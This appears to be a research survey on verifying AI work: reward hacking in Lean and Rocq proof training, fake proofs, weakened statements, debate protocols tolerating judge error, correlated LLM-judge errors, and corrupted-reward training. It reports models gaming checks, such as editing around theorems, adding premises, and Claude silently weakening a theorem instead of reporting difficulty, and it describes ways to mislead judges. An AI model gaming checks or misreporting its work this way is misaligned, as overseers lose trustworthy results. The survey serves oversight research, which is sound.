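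Lean's advice has become stricter since the incident. In June 2026, Lean's manual described comparator as using the official kernel "and/or an external checker". The current manual tells users to run several independently written kernels whenever a proof might be malicious, which explicitly includes "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs". Lean now comes with five kernels, of which two have correctness proofs and a third has a partial one. The manual still lists assumptions that no kernel can remove, including that the sandbox is secure and the theorem is stated correctly.

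### Faults around the kernel

A model in training rarely needs a bug in Lean's kernel to earn reward without proving the theorem it was given. Its reward comes from a harness, the software that sends proofs to Lean and turns the results into a score, and the harness may have Lean check the wrong thing.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in the training of a 560-billion-parameter model by the Chinese company Meituan. Around step 80 of reinforcement learning, the share of proofs that passed jumped. The harness, which the team had taken from open-source tools, confirmed that the file compiled and that the target theorem still had its original wording. But the model could edit everything around the theorem, and it had learned to add commands and definitions that made the theorem pass without a real proof.

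The team wrote a stricter check that looks for such additions, then resumed training from step 80 with the repaired reward. They compared the two versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

| Check | Trained on the faulty reward | Trained on the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| The file compiles | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| It also contains the original theorem | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| It also passes the stricter check | 27.9% | 48.7% |

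The cheating model looked far better than the repaired model under the old check, but it produced little more than half as many valid proofs. Of its proofs that passed the old check, 71% were fake, meaning they failed the stricter check. The repair reduced that share to 29%.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model from 2025, benefited from a different fault. An old version of Lean could report success for an unfinished proof without the usual warning. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, examined every proof by this model that had compiled and passed the usual text search for "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. They listed the assumptions behind each proof and found that some relied on an unproved placeholder. Excluding those proofs removed 4 apparent successes on PutnamBench, a collection of competition problems, when the model had 32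 attempts per problem and 8 when it had 128. With a method that searches through proof plans, the numbers removed were 11 and 19, respectively. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the larger numbers to the search method.

The same list of assumptions exposes a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem short enough to fit in a screenshot. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.6 to find a function whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition. The disagreement yields a contradiction, from which the proof follows. Lean's editor marked the theorem as checked. Lean lets a proof rely on the result of compiled code as long as the proof's assumptions show it, and here they did, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean's developers merged a fix for the most urgent part of the problem about three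 hours after the report and finished the rest within five days.

These faults are easy to exploit but also easy to fix. A developer who ran comparator with several kernels and permitted only Lean's standard assumptions would have rejected every fake proof described here that left the kernel intact.

### Proving a weaker statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what someone intended. Changing the statement is often the easiest way to get a proof accepted.

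Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, saw this happen while supervising Claude Opus 4.6 in Rocq, another proof assistant. The task was to prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the behaviour of programs. If a program was still running when its allotted steps ran out, the theorem had to show that the compiled version also keeps running for at least as many steps. The usual method of proof fails here because the compiled version can take fewer steps than the original. Claude removed the requirement on the number of steps instead of reporting the difficulty, then used zero as the number, and the proof passed. The change was discovered only during work on the top-level theorem.

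The same thing can happen without anyone cheating. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes an inequality that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved very quickly. An exponent meant to be 3/2 was actually 1, because the formal version used whole-number division. An AI assistant had written the formal statement, and Tao took the blame for not reviewing it carefully enough. Similarly, Harmonic's Aristotle system solved Problem 124 on the list of Paul Erdős's open problems, but in a weaker version than Erdős intended. No one noticed the mistake in the statement until the system found a trivial proof.

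Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), who recount the Erdős case in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, searched five widely used collections of Lean problems for such mistakes. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems, counting different editions of the same collection separately. Most warnings only mark places that deserve a second look, but in 398 cases the checks proved that something was wrong, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem. Half of those cases came from one collection that declared statements as axioms, which a model could cite as already proved.

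Such mistakes can also lower a model's score. Two older models had solved none of 20 statements that were impossible to prove. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Correcting weakened statements in another collection lowered the models' scores.

How often models exploit their control over the statement seems to depend on the circumstances. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which had to translate the premises into Lean and then prove or disprove a conclusion. When the models did both in one pass, the researchers found no systematic cheating, even when the prompt told them to prove the wrong answer and hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models usually reported failure instead.

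In another version, the models had to commit to a translation before starting the proof. GPT-5 then added premises in 107 of 909 attempts, and in more than half of those cases it assumed the conclusion. Comparing the two stages immediately reveals the added premises. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation it had committed to, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise at the start. In one case it noted that a reading "would make the theorem trivial" and then chose that reading. Its errors were harder to detect because the translation and the proof were consistent with each other. Neither model was trained on these problems, which may explain why they cheated less than Meituan's did.

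Comparator protects well against changes to the theorem statement. Someone writes the theorem in advance in a trusted file, and comparator rejects any submission whose theorem, or any definition it depends on, differs from that file. This doesn't work if the task leaves a definition for the model to fill in. In an example from Lean's documentation for comparator, the task asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by having the model choose an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. The model can give the hypothesis itself as the answer, and the proof is immediate.

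The trusted file also has to be right. In an experiment in *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026), one wrong definition several layers down changed the meaning of every theorem in the project, so reading the main theorem is not enough. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that 19% of an AI system's translations of graduate-level analysis differed in meaning from the original. Its example is the theorem that a continuous function on a nonempty compact set has a maximum, which becomes false if the translation leaves out the condition that the set is nonempty.

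Some errors of this kind can be caught automatically. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses problems that have exactly one correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to the same formal problem, the translation must be wrong. This test flagged 1.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's translations and 5.4% of those by open models built for this task. The true error rates are probably higher, since the test misses wrong translations when the provers prove fewer than two answers.

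With formal checking, people still have to judge whether the right statement was proved, but that is usually a much smaller task than checking the proof. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, while the theorem itself takes one line. A reader who understands that line and the definitions behind it doesn't need to read the proof. But nobody knows how to write a claim such as "this model is safe to release" as a formal statement.

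### Repairing a kernel and repairing a judge

The Collatz bug is no reason to doubt other machine-checked results. Exploiting it required a metaprogram built to get a malformed definition past Lean's ordinary checks, and someone writing an honest proof would have no reason to include one. Anyone can also run an old proof through the corrected kernel, and if it still passes, it did not depend on the bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, one of Lean's main rivals.

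The flaw was also precise enough for one person to reduce it to a short example and for others to repair it within an hour. Flaws in human and LLM judges are rarely this easy to isolate and fix. Blocking one exploit of an LLM judge can let another take its place, and a human judge's weaknesses can't be fixed with a software patch.

But a kernel bug is unusually valuable because the same trick can prove any false statement. A spectacular fake attracts expert readers, and the Collatz disproof lasted three days. In reinforcement learning, a model might submit thousands of proofs of theorems that no one cares about. If one of them happened to exploit a bug, training would reinforce the trick, and no expert would be reading the proofs to catch it.

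Max and Thomas, who wrote the LessWrong post, have a $256 bet on this danger. Max wins if, by September 2027, someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator but takes experienced Lean programmers at least 48 hours to expose as flawed. Max expects developers to train models heavily on Lean and expects this training to produce cheats, and notes that reward hacking may have led OpenAI to some of the bugs it reported.

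Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but thinks the community will spot fake proofs quickly. The exported proof is inert data, so experts can examine it safely with as many tools as they like, and a trick that gets a fake proof past the kernel tends to look odd in another tool. For instance, converting the faulty Collatz definition back into ordinary source code immediately produces an error. Thomas worries more about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, and admits to having given little thought to errors in the trusted statement.

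## Can a protocol stay sound when the judge is wrong on some questions?

Nobody can patch a human judge the way Lean's developers patched the kernel, so a protocol that relies on human judgement has to work even when the judge is wrong about some questions. Several proposals try to limit the damage from wrong answers, and most assume a limit on how often the judge is wrong.

### Where a safety case needs the limit

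A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does machine-learning research inside an AI company. The agent works in an isolated data centre and sends back a research paper. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results, so the company trains it through debate to give correct answers.

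The company can't check directly whether the answers are correct. The safety case therefore compares debate with an imaginary exhaustive version, in which the debaters write out every argument and counterargument and a judge rules at the end of every branch. Real debate has to give nearly the same results as this exhaustive version, and the exhaustive version has to be right on most tasks. Whether it is right depends partly on the judges. A model that imitates human judges does the judging, so the safety case makes two claims about error:

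- The human judgement that the model imitates has bounded systematic error compared with reality.
- The model has bounded systematic error compared with that human judgement.

If people are wrong on at most 1% of questions and the model's answers differ from theirs on at most 1%, the model is wrong on at most 2%, the sum of the two limits.

Trial debates could support the first claim, especially in subjects like mathematics where researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers. But good results there may not carry over to other subjects. People may also have biases that nobody has noticed, and nobody knows what level of error is low enough. The main threat to the second claim is a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the agent. Tests showing that the model is incapable of this would help, but a sufficiently capable judge model might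 not pass them.

The rest of the safety case tolerates some errors, as long as a small number of them can't cause a disaster. Suppose sabotage takes 50 bad actions and the agent takes 10,000 actions before the company resets the data centre. An error rate of 0.1% allows about ten bad actions, which is too few for sabotage, but an error rate of 1% allows about a hundred, which is enough.

Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest letting the debaters block the kinds of claims that people often get wrong, as one remedy.

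### Letting Bob overrule the judge

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) develops a version of this idea. Human judgement is again an oracle, *H*, whose answers may vary from person to person. A long computation, such as the exhaustive debate, queries *H* many times. Asking enough people corrects for random variation. But if *H* is systematically wrong about something, the computation has to reach the right conclusion through other questions, which Irving considers a demanding requirement.

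Irving instead starts with a computation that would be safe if *H* made no errors, or only random ones, and adds an explicit assumption about the systematic errors:

*H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution μ

The distribution μ describes how often each question comes up. Nobody has to know which questions *H* gets wrong. The protocol uses the assumption by letting Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, overrule the judge. Bob rejects certain questions, and whenever the debate reaches one of them, he replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes. The rejected questions may have a total probability of at most ε under μ.

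If the assumption holds, the judge makes few enough errors that Bob is allowed to reject them all. When Alice's claim is false, a Bob who knows where the errors are can replace exactly those answers with the right ones, so Alice loses. But Bob can also reject correct answers when her claim is true, so she needs an argument that survives any change to a fraction ε of the answers. If both players have unlimited computing power, the result is an equilibrium in which Alice can win if and only if such an argument exists.

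Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob may rewrite ten answers. If Alice's claim rests on a single answer, Bob can rewrite that answer and win, even if the claim is true. If her claim rests on the majority of 21 independent answers, all of them true, Bob can reverse ten and Alice still wins by 11 to 10.

Alice loses that majority if the judge is wrong about just one of the 21 answers, because that mistake and Bob's ten rewrites leave her with ten answers against eleven. She needs 41 answers to keep a majority after ten mistakes by the judge and ten rewrites by Bob. Her evidence must therefore make up more than 2ε of the questions in μ if the judge gets all of it right, and more than 4ε in the worst case.

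The rule would have helped in the earlier example of a million contracts, where the judge wrongly called ten harmless contracts unfair. Bob could correct those ten answers, so Alice could no longer win by overstating the count by one. But she also couldn't prove an exact count, because Bob could shift a true count by ten. She could only prove that the count is within 20 of some number, which allows for ten errors by the judge and ten rewrites.

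Bob can't write out a list of rejected questions in advance, because there are far too many possible questions. Irving replaces the list with a frozen copy of Bob, named Cliff:

1. The debaters receive the question they are to debate.
2. The developer saves a copy of Bob's state at that moment. This is Cliff.
3. The developer draws questions from μ and asks Cliff which ones it would reject, to make sure that the share is no more than ε.
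4. Alice and Bob debate. If they reach a question for the judge that Cliff rejects, Bob sets the answer.

Cliff returns to its saved state before each question, so it can't adapt its rejections to the course of the debate. The third step uses no human judgement, since only Cliff answers. With ε at 1%, a developer could ask 5,000 questions and disqualify any Cliff that rejects more than 75 of them. More than 99% of the time, this would catch a Cliff that rejects 2% of questions.

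Before the debate starts, Cliff must know every answer that Bob will need to overrule during it, and Irving thinks this could be very hard. Building Cliff gradually as the debate goes deeper might help, but different branches of an argument can lead to overlapping questions, and Irving doesn't know how to divide the allowance among them. It is also unclear how much of the equilibrium result holds when the debaters have limited computing power.

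### Which questions count towards the 1%?

Irving considers two candidates for μ, and they can be very different. The natural distribution consists of the questions people normally face, and the induced distribution consists of the questions that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well.

Suppose the judge is wrong about ten of the 1,000 questions. If every question comes up equally often, the judge errs 1% of the time. But a dishonest debater can win on those ten questions, so training will reward it for steering debates towards them. If, after training, 90% of debates end on one of the ten, the judge is wrong in 90% of debates, even though its opinions haven't changed.

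Whether Bob's power to overrule the judge solves this depends on which distribution the developer uses. Under the natural distribution, the ten questions make up 1% of the total, so a 1% limit lets Bob reject them all. Under the induced distribution, each makes up about 9% of the questions asked, so the same limit doesn't let him reject any.

The natural distribution fails in a different case. Trained debaters might end up asking the judge strange questions that together make up less than 1% of the questions people naturally face. Bob could then reject every question in the debate, and no true claim could win.

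A developer can always find the induced distribution of questions by watching the trained debaters, but may not know the natural distribution. Testing the judge on induced questions is more informative, though further training can change those questions, so the developer would have to keep repeating the test.

Even a reliable limit on the judge's errors would not directly limit the errors of the model trained on its verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, show that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in learning. They criticise earlier theory for analysing debate as a game between debaters and mostly ignoring its role as a training method.

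### Can anyone measure ε?

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known correct answer. Irving replied that a team of experts with more time can sometimes give more accurate answers, and a developer who knows μ can compare ordinary judges with that team. Otherwise, the developer can raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate the developer can guard against while the system still makes progress, and the judge's actual error rate may be higher. Comparing judges with experts misses any error that the experts also make.

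Checking a judge for contradictions is another partial test. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give AI models pairs of opposite claims, one claim at a time, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so these errors can be counted without an answer key. The same test would work on people. It could show that a judge's error rate is higher than the assumed ε, but not that it is low enough, because a judge who accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is still consistent.

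Wei Dai also doubted that hard questions have robust arguments at all. Suppose a debate is about one computer program, and an oracle can determine whether any given program eventually stops. Only a tiny fraction of programs are relevant to that one, so Bob can change all of the oracle's relevant answers and stay within his allowance. Irving's reply did not address this objection.

The example is extreme, but more ordinary questions have the same problem. With ε at 1%, Alice's evidence has to make up more than 2% of all the questions in μ. If μ covers everything people normally get asked, the evidence on a specialised question will be far less than that. A developer could restrict μ to questions about the topic, but if the topic is difficult, people may be wrong on much more than 1% of them.

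Irving points out elsewhere that systematic human bias can make the exhaustive computation unsafe before anyone tries to shorten it with debate. A robust protocol may compensate for some kinds of bias but not all. Irving's example is using scalable oversight for automated safety research, where people "love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". If most judges share that optimism, it could affect far more than 1% of the questions that matter.

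### How a decomposition spreads errors

Whether Alice's argument survives wrong answers depends on how she divides her claim into parts. In the protocol from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim, and Alice splits that one in turn. After a fixed number of levels, the judge rules on the remaining subclaim.

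The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from complexity theory written here as ρ. Bob gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of answers whose reversal would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1 in total. He uses the weights with the smallest possible sum, and that sum is ρ. Bob then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing her false answers would overturn it, so those answers weigh at least 1 out of a total of ρ, and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

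In the paper's main example, a claim counts as true if a majority of the published papers on the subject support it. The table gives exact values for 99 papers and also includes the majority of 21 from the previous example.

| Alice's argument | False answers needed to overturn it | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, and she says 66 support her | 17 | 3.9 | At least 26% |
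| Majority of 99, and she says 50 support her | 1 | 50 | At least 2% |
| All 99 must support her | 1 | 99 | At least 1% |
| Majority of 21, and she says all 21 support her | 11 | 1.9 | At least 52% |

Bob only has to understand the structure of Alice's argument well enough to calculate the weights. He can do this without knowing which of her answers are false, so obfuscated arguments don't defeat him. The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives a stronger guarantee. Honest play is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this holds for every individual question, whereas the older guarantee holds only on average.

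The number of repetitions needed rises quickly with depth. Over *d* levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With ρ at 4 and five levels, this bound is 1 in 1,024, so the debaters need about 4,700 repetitions to catch a false claim 99% of the time. That is far less work than judging all 9.5 billion subclaims at the bottom of a five-level tree with 99 branches at each split. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. With ρ at 50, five levels would require hundreds of millions of human answers.

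Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols rely on a special case of the same property. If a computation gives the right result even when 1% of the answers are wrong, its ρ is at most 100.

Li and colleagues define a final subclaim as true if the judge says it is, so their theorems don't directly cover a mistaken judge. But by the same figures, Alice needs the judge to confirm only one false subclaim if all 99 must be true, and 17 if a majority must be. Suppose she can mislead the judge on only 12 of her 17 false subclaims. Bob still has a 5 in 66 chance of picking one of the other five each time, and if she repeats the same falsehoods, he will catch her within 40 repetitions about 96% of the time.

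This protection weakens as the argument gets deeper. With one level, overturning a 66-to-33 majority takes wrong answers on 17% of the subclaims. With two levels, someone who can choose where the errors fall needs only 17% of 17%, or 2.9%, and with three levels 0.5%. Errors on 1% of the final subclaims could therefore overturn a three-level argument if they fell in the worst places. Stronger evidence at each level helps. Overturning an argument built from unanimous votes of 21 takes errors on at least 3.9% of the final subclaims, even with five levels.

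Scattered errors are much less harmful. If the judge were wrong about a random 10% of the 99 papers, a 66-to-33 majority would almost never flip, and each further level of voting would make an error even less likely.

But Alice chooses the decomposition, so she has some control over where the errors fall. She could cite 17 papers that all use the same statistical method, with a flaw the judge doesn't recognise. The judge would then accept all 17 for the same reason, and requiring 17 false answers would offer no more protection than requiring one.

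### Voting when judges share a weakness

Asking several judges helps less when they share weaknesses. If an argument misleads each of five judges 20% of the time, independently of the others, it misleads a majority only about 6% of the time. If all five have exactly the same weakness, it misleads the majority 20% of the time. Suppose instead that the argument misleads all the judges at once 10% of the time, and otherwise misleads each one independently, often enough that each is still misled 20% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong 11% of the time, and adding judges cannot bring that below 10%.

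Independent judges would be very useful in Irving's protocol. If each of five judges were wrong about its own random 1% of questions, the majority would be wrong about only one question in 100,000. Bob would need a far smaller allowance, so Alice would need far less evidence to prove a true claim. If all five judges were wrong about the same questions, voting would not reduce ε.

Recent studies suggest that AI judges share a large part of their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer to each of the 1,000 questions was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured the correlation between two judges' errors on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they make exactly the same errors. The average was 0.39. A standard formula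 converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

independent votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2. More judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some questions being harder than others. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy or using a more elaborate statistical method recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. On the same measure, human annotators were less alike, with their votes equivalent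 to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

A test on Colombian law gave a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

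Better judges don't necessarily have more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker models to a panel of six frontier models raised its independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but a panel's errors can be more independent simply because it includes judges who make more of them. A majority of the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a majority of the first three models.

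Choosing judges from different developers may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But in Hossain and colleagues' tests, frontier judges from different developers had nearly the same correlation as those from a single developer.

A formula from Gorbett and colleagues helps explain why a lower correlation may bring little benefit. If two judges accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept the same false claim with probability

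*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *r* √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers that rate to 8.2%, while halving each judge's error rate at the original correlation lowers it to 4.2%. In one test, Gorbett and colleagues read models' verdicts from their internal activations. Pairing models from different families, rather than the same family, lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, and the rate at which both accepted the same false claim from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers read the activations another way, the rate for mixed pairs was slightly higher.

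None of these studies had an AI trying to mislead the panel. A debater rewarded for winning majority votes would learn the arguments that mislead most of the judges at once, so the judges could be more correlated than they were on ordinary questions. Hossain and colleagues simulated a weakness confined to some of the judges. They reversed the reference answer on up to 20% of the comparisons, where the judges most influenced by the order of the responses already favoured the worse response. The correlation among all the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent. But even when at least three quarters of the judges agreed, their verdict was right only 79% of the time. A debater who had found such a weakness would only need to mislead a majority of the judges.

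Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate and similar protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. The problem applies to Alice's subclaims as well as to the judges' votes.

### Errors that the debater causes

Most of these results treat the judge's pattern of errors as fixed before the debate begins. In a comment on Irving's post, Roger Dearnaley called for a much more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and Dearnaley notes that manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. Holland and colleagues point out that an argument can also influence later judgements, even when the verdict on the argument itself is correct.

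A fixed-error model can cover some manipulation if the "question" includes everything the judge reads. Adding a misleading phrase to an easy question then makes it a different question, which the judge gets wrong. Irving's assumption still holds if all such questions have total probability less than ε under μ. But Alice can invent as many misleading versions as she likes, and she can use them often even if people rarely meet them in ordinary life.

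| Approach | Errors it tolerates | Does it cover errors the debater causes? |
|---|---|---|
| Bob overrules the judge (Irving) | Wrong answers on up to ε of the questions in μ | Only if everything the judge reads is part of the question and the misleading versions fit within ε |
| Sensitivity limit (Li and colleagues) | False subclaims by Alice, with a judge whose answers count as correct | No |
| Robust single-prover proofs (Chen and colleagues) | False entries in the prover's record, with a fixed oracle | No |
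| Majority vote | Errors by a minority of the judges | Only if the manipulation fails on most of them |
| Repeated checks (Zhang and colleagues) | A limited chance of error in each check | Yes, if the limit holds after anything the AI might say |

Zhang and colleagues prove the only theorem in the table that directly covers errors the AI causes. In their model, one AI makes a claim and a person checks it over several rounds. In their example, the AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, then in each round draws one at random and asks the AI for the records that show it is met. The organiser rejects the schedule if any check fails.

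If the list has *J* requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correctly performed check exposes the conflict with probability at least 1/*J*. Let *c* be the lowest probability that the organiser performs a check correctly, whatever the AI has just said. A false claim then passes any one check with probability at most

1 − *c*/*J*

The organiser accepts the schedule once it has passed enough checks to bring the product of these probabilities down to a chosen limit, such as 5%. The theorem guarantees that an AI's chance of getting a false claim accepted never exceeds that limit, even if the AI adapts each answer to what happened before.

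With ten requirements and *c* at 99%, the organiser needs 29 passed checks, and a correct schedule from an honest AI passes them all at least 75% of the time. With *c* at 90%, the organiser needs 32, and that guarantee drops to 3%, because each check is another chance for the organiser to make a mistake.

Manipulation can lower *c*, the organiser's reliability. Suppose a misleading answer can reduce it from 99% to 50%. The formula must then use 50%, which raises the number of checks to 59. An honest AI doesn't mislead the organiser, so it would still get a correct schedule accepted at least 55% of the time. If some answer could make the organiser certain to perform the check wrongly, *c* would be zero and no number of checks would be enough.

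The theorem doesn't provide a way to find *c*, so each application has to supply it. An average over ordinary use isn't enough, because the limit has to hold for the most misleading answer the AI could give. Such a limit is more plausible for comparing two times with a fixed record than for judging an argument. The organiser can also spend some rounds following up suspicious answers, as long as the rest stay random. If half of the rounds are random, a reliable organiser needs about 60 passed checks instead of 29. But the method also needs a complete list of requirements to draw from, which nobody can write for a claim like "this research plan is sound".

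## Can feedback be arranged so that corrupting it earns nothing?

Even when nobody knows how often a judge will be wrong, a developer can change how training uses its verdicts. Hardening an LLM judge reduces its exposure to each exploit, so corruption succeeds less often. The alternative is to let corruption succeed and produce a false score, but not credit that score in training to the behaviour that caused it. In the inequality at the start of this reference, *R* then falls to zero for the cheat, whatever its chance of success.

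### True and observed reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave the problem a mathematical form. An agent moves between states, which are the situations it can be in. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which measures what the designer wants. The agent never sees it and receives only an observed reward:

observed reward in state *x* = *C<sub>x</sub>*(true reward in state *x*)

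The corruption function *C* can differ from state to state. Where the feedback works properly, *C* leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a house-cleaning robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state *C* turns every true reward into 1.

Their first result is a "no free lunch" theorem. If the true reward and the corruption can take any form, every strategy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible strategy. The shortfall is how much less true reward the agent earns than an agent that knew the environment from the start would.

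The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Suppose that over 100 steps the best strategy earns a total true reward of 90 and the worst earns 10. In the mirror environment, every true reward *r* becomes 1 − *r*, and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards as before. The agent therefore can't choose a different strategy for each environment. A strategy that earns *x* in the first earns 100 − *x* in the second, where the best possible total is also 90. It falls short by 90 − *x* in the first and by *x* − 10 in the second. These shortfalls add up to 80, so at least one is 40 or more, which is half the largest possible shortfall.

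An agent that relies on ordinary feedback can still fail under milder assumptions. Everitt and colleagues construct environments where feedback is corrupt in at most two states, most states have a reasonably high true reward and the agent can move freely. Even an agent that accounts for the corruption and tries to maximise the true reward can settle in a state with almost none. With 100 states, it can miss out on 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 at every step, for as long as it runs.

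The agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if the shower corrupts the reward observed there, no other observation contradicts it. Everitt and colleagues consider "decoupled" feedback, where the agent can learn in one state about the reward of another. For example, a person might occasionally give a careful evaluation of a situation the agent is not currently in.

The table extends the robot example with invented numbers. The robot knows that its sensor fails in at most one of three places.

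| Where the robot receives the report | Reward reported for the kitchen | Reward reported for the hall | Reward reported for the shower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary feedback, the robot learns only each place's report about itself: 1 in the kitchen, 0 in the hall and 1 in the shower. At most one of these reports is false, but it could be any of them, so the shower looks as good as the kitchen. With decoupled feedback, the robot also receives reports about the shower when it is in the kitchen and the hall, and both are 0. If the shower's true value were 1, the sensor would have failed in two places. The true value must therefore be 0, and the shower's report about itself is false.

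In general, if at most *q* states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by taking the majority vote of reports from more than 2*q* states, or from a single report in a state known to be safe. Like voting among judges, the majority vote fails if most of the reports share the same error.

Decoupled feedback protects against tampering and against reading flaws that depend on where the agent is. Suppose the AI in the earlier example of company records has altered the grading software on one machine. Grading a stored copy of its memo on other machines would reveal the false score. But if the memo itself misleads reviewers, or contains a string that the software always accepts, the same error will occur on every machine and all the reports will agree. Everitt and colleagues say that human irrationality and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

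### Scoring one action while taking another

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned decoupling into a training method. The feedback is approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. If the supervisor rated every proposed action before the agent carried it out, no action could affect its own rating, but the agent would have to wait for a person at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

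1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
3. It separately draws a second action from the same policy, called the query, which it does not carry out.
4. The supervisor rates the query. The agent receives this rating after its own action has taken effect, so the action may have corrupted it.
5. Training makes the query more or less likely, depending on the rating. It does not use the rating to adjust the action that the agent carried out.

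Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. Working deserves a rating of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating, whichever action is being rated. At first, the agent chooses each action half the time.

| Method | Average rating for working | Average rating for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the action carried out | 1 | 10 |
| Rate a separate query | 6 | 5 |
| Rate a separate query, but tampering raises only ratings of tampering | 1 | 5 |

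In the second row, tampering still happens half of the time, but it adds an average of 5 to both ratings, so working keeps its advantage of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is then the same as it would be without tampering. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering for this to work.

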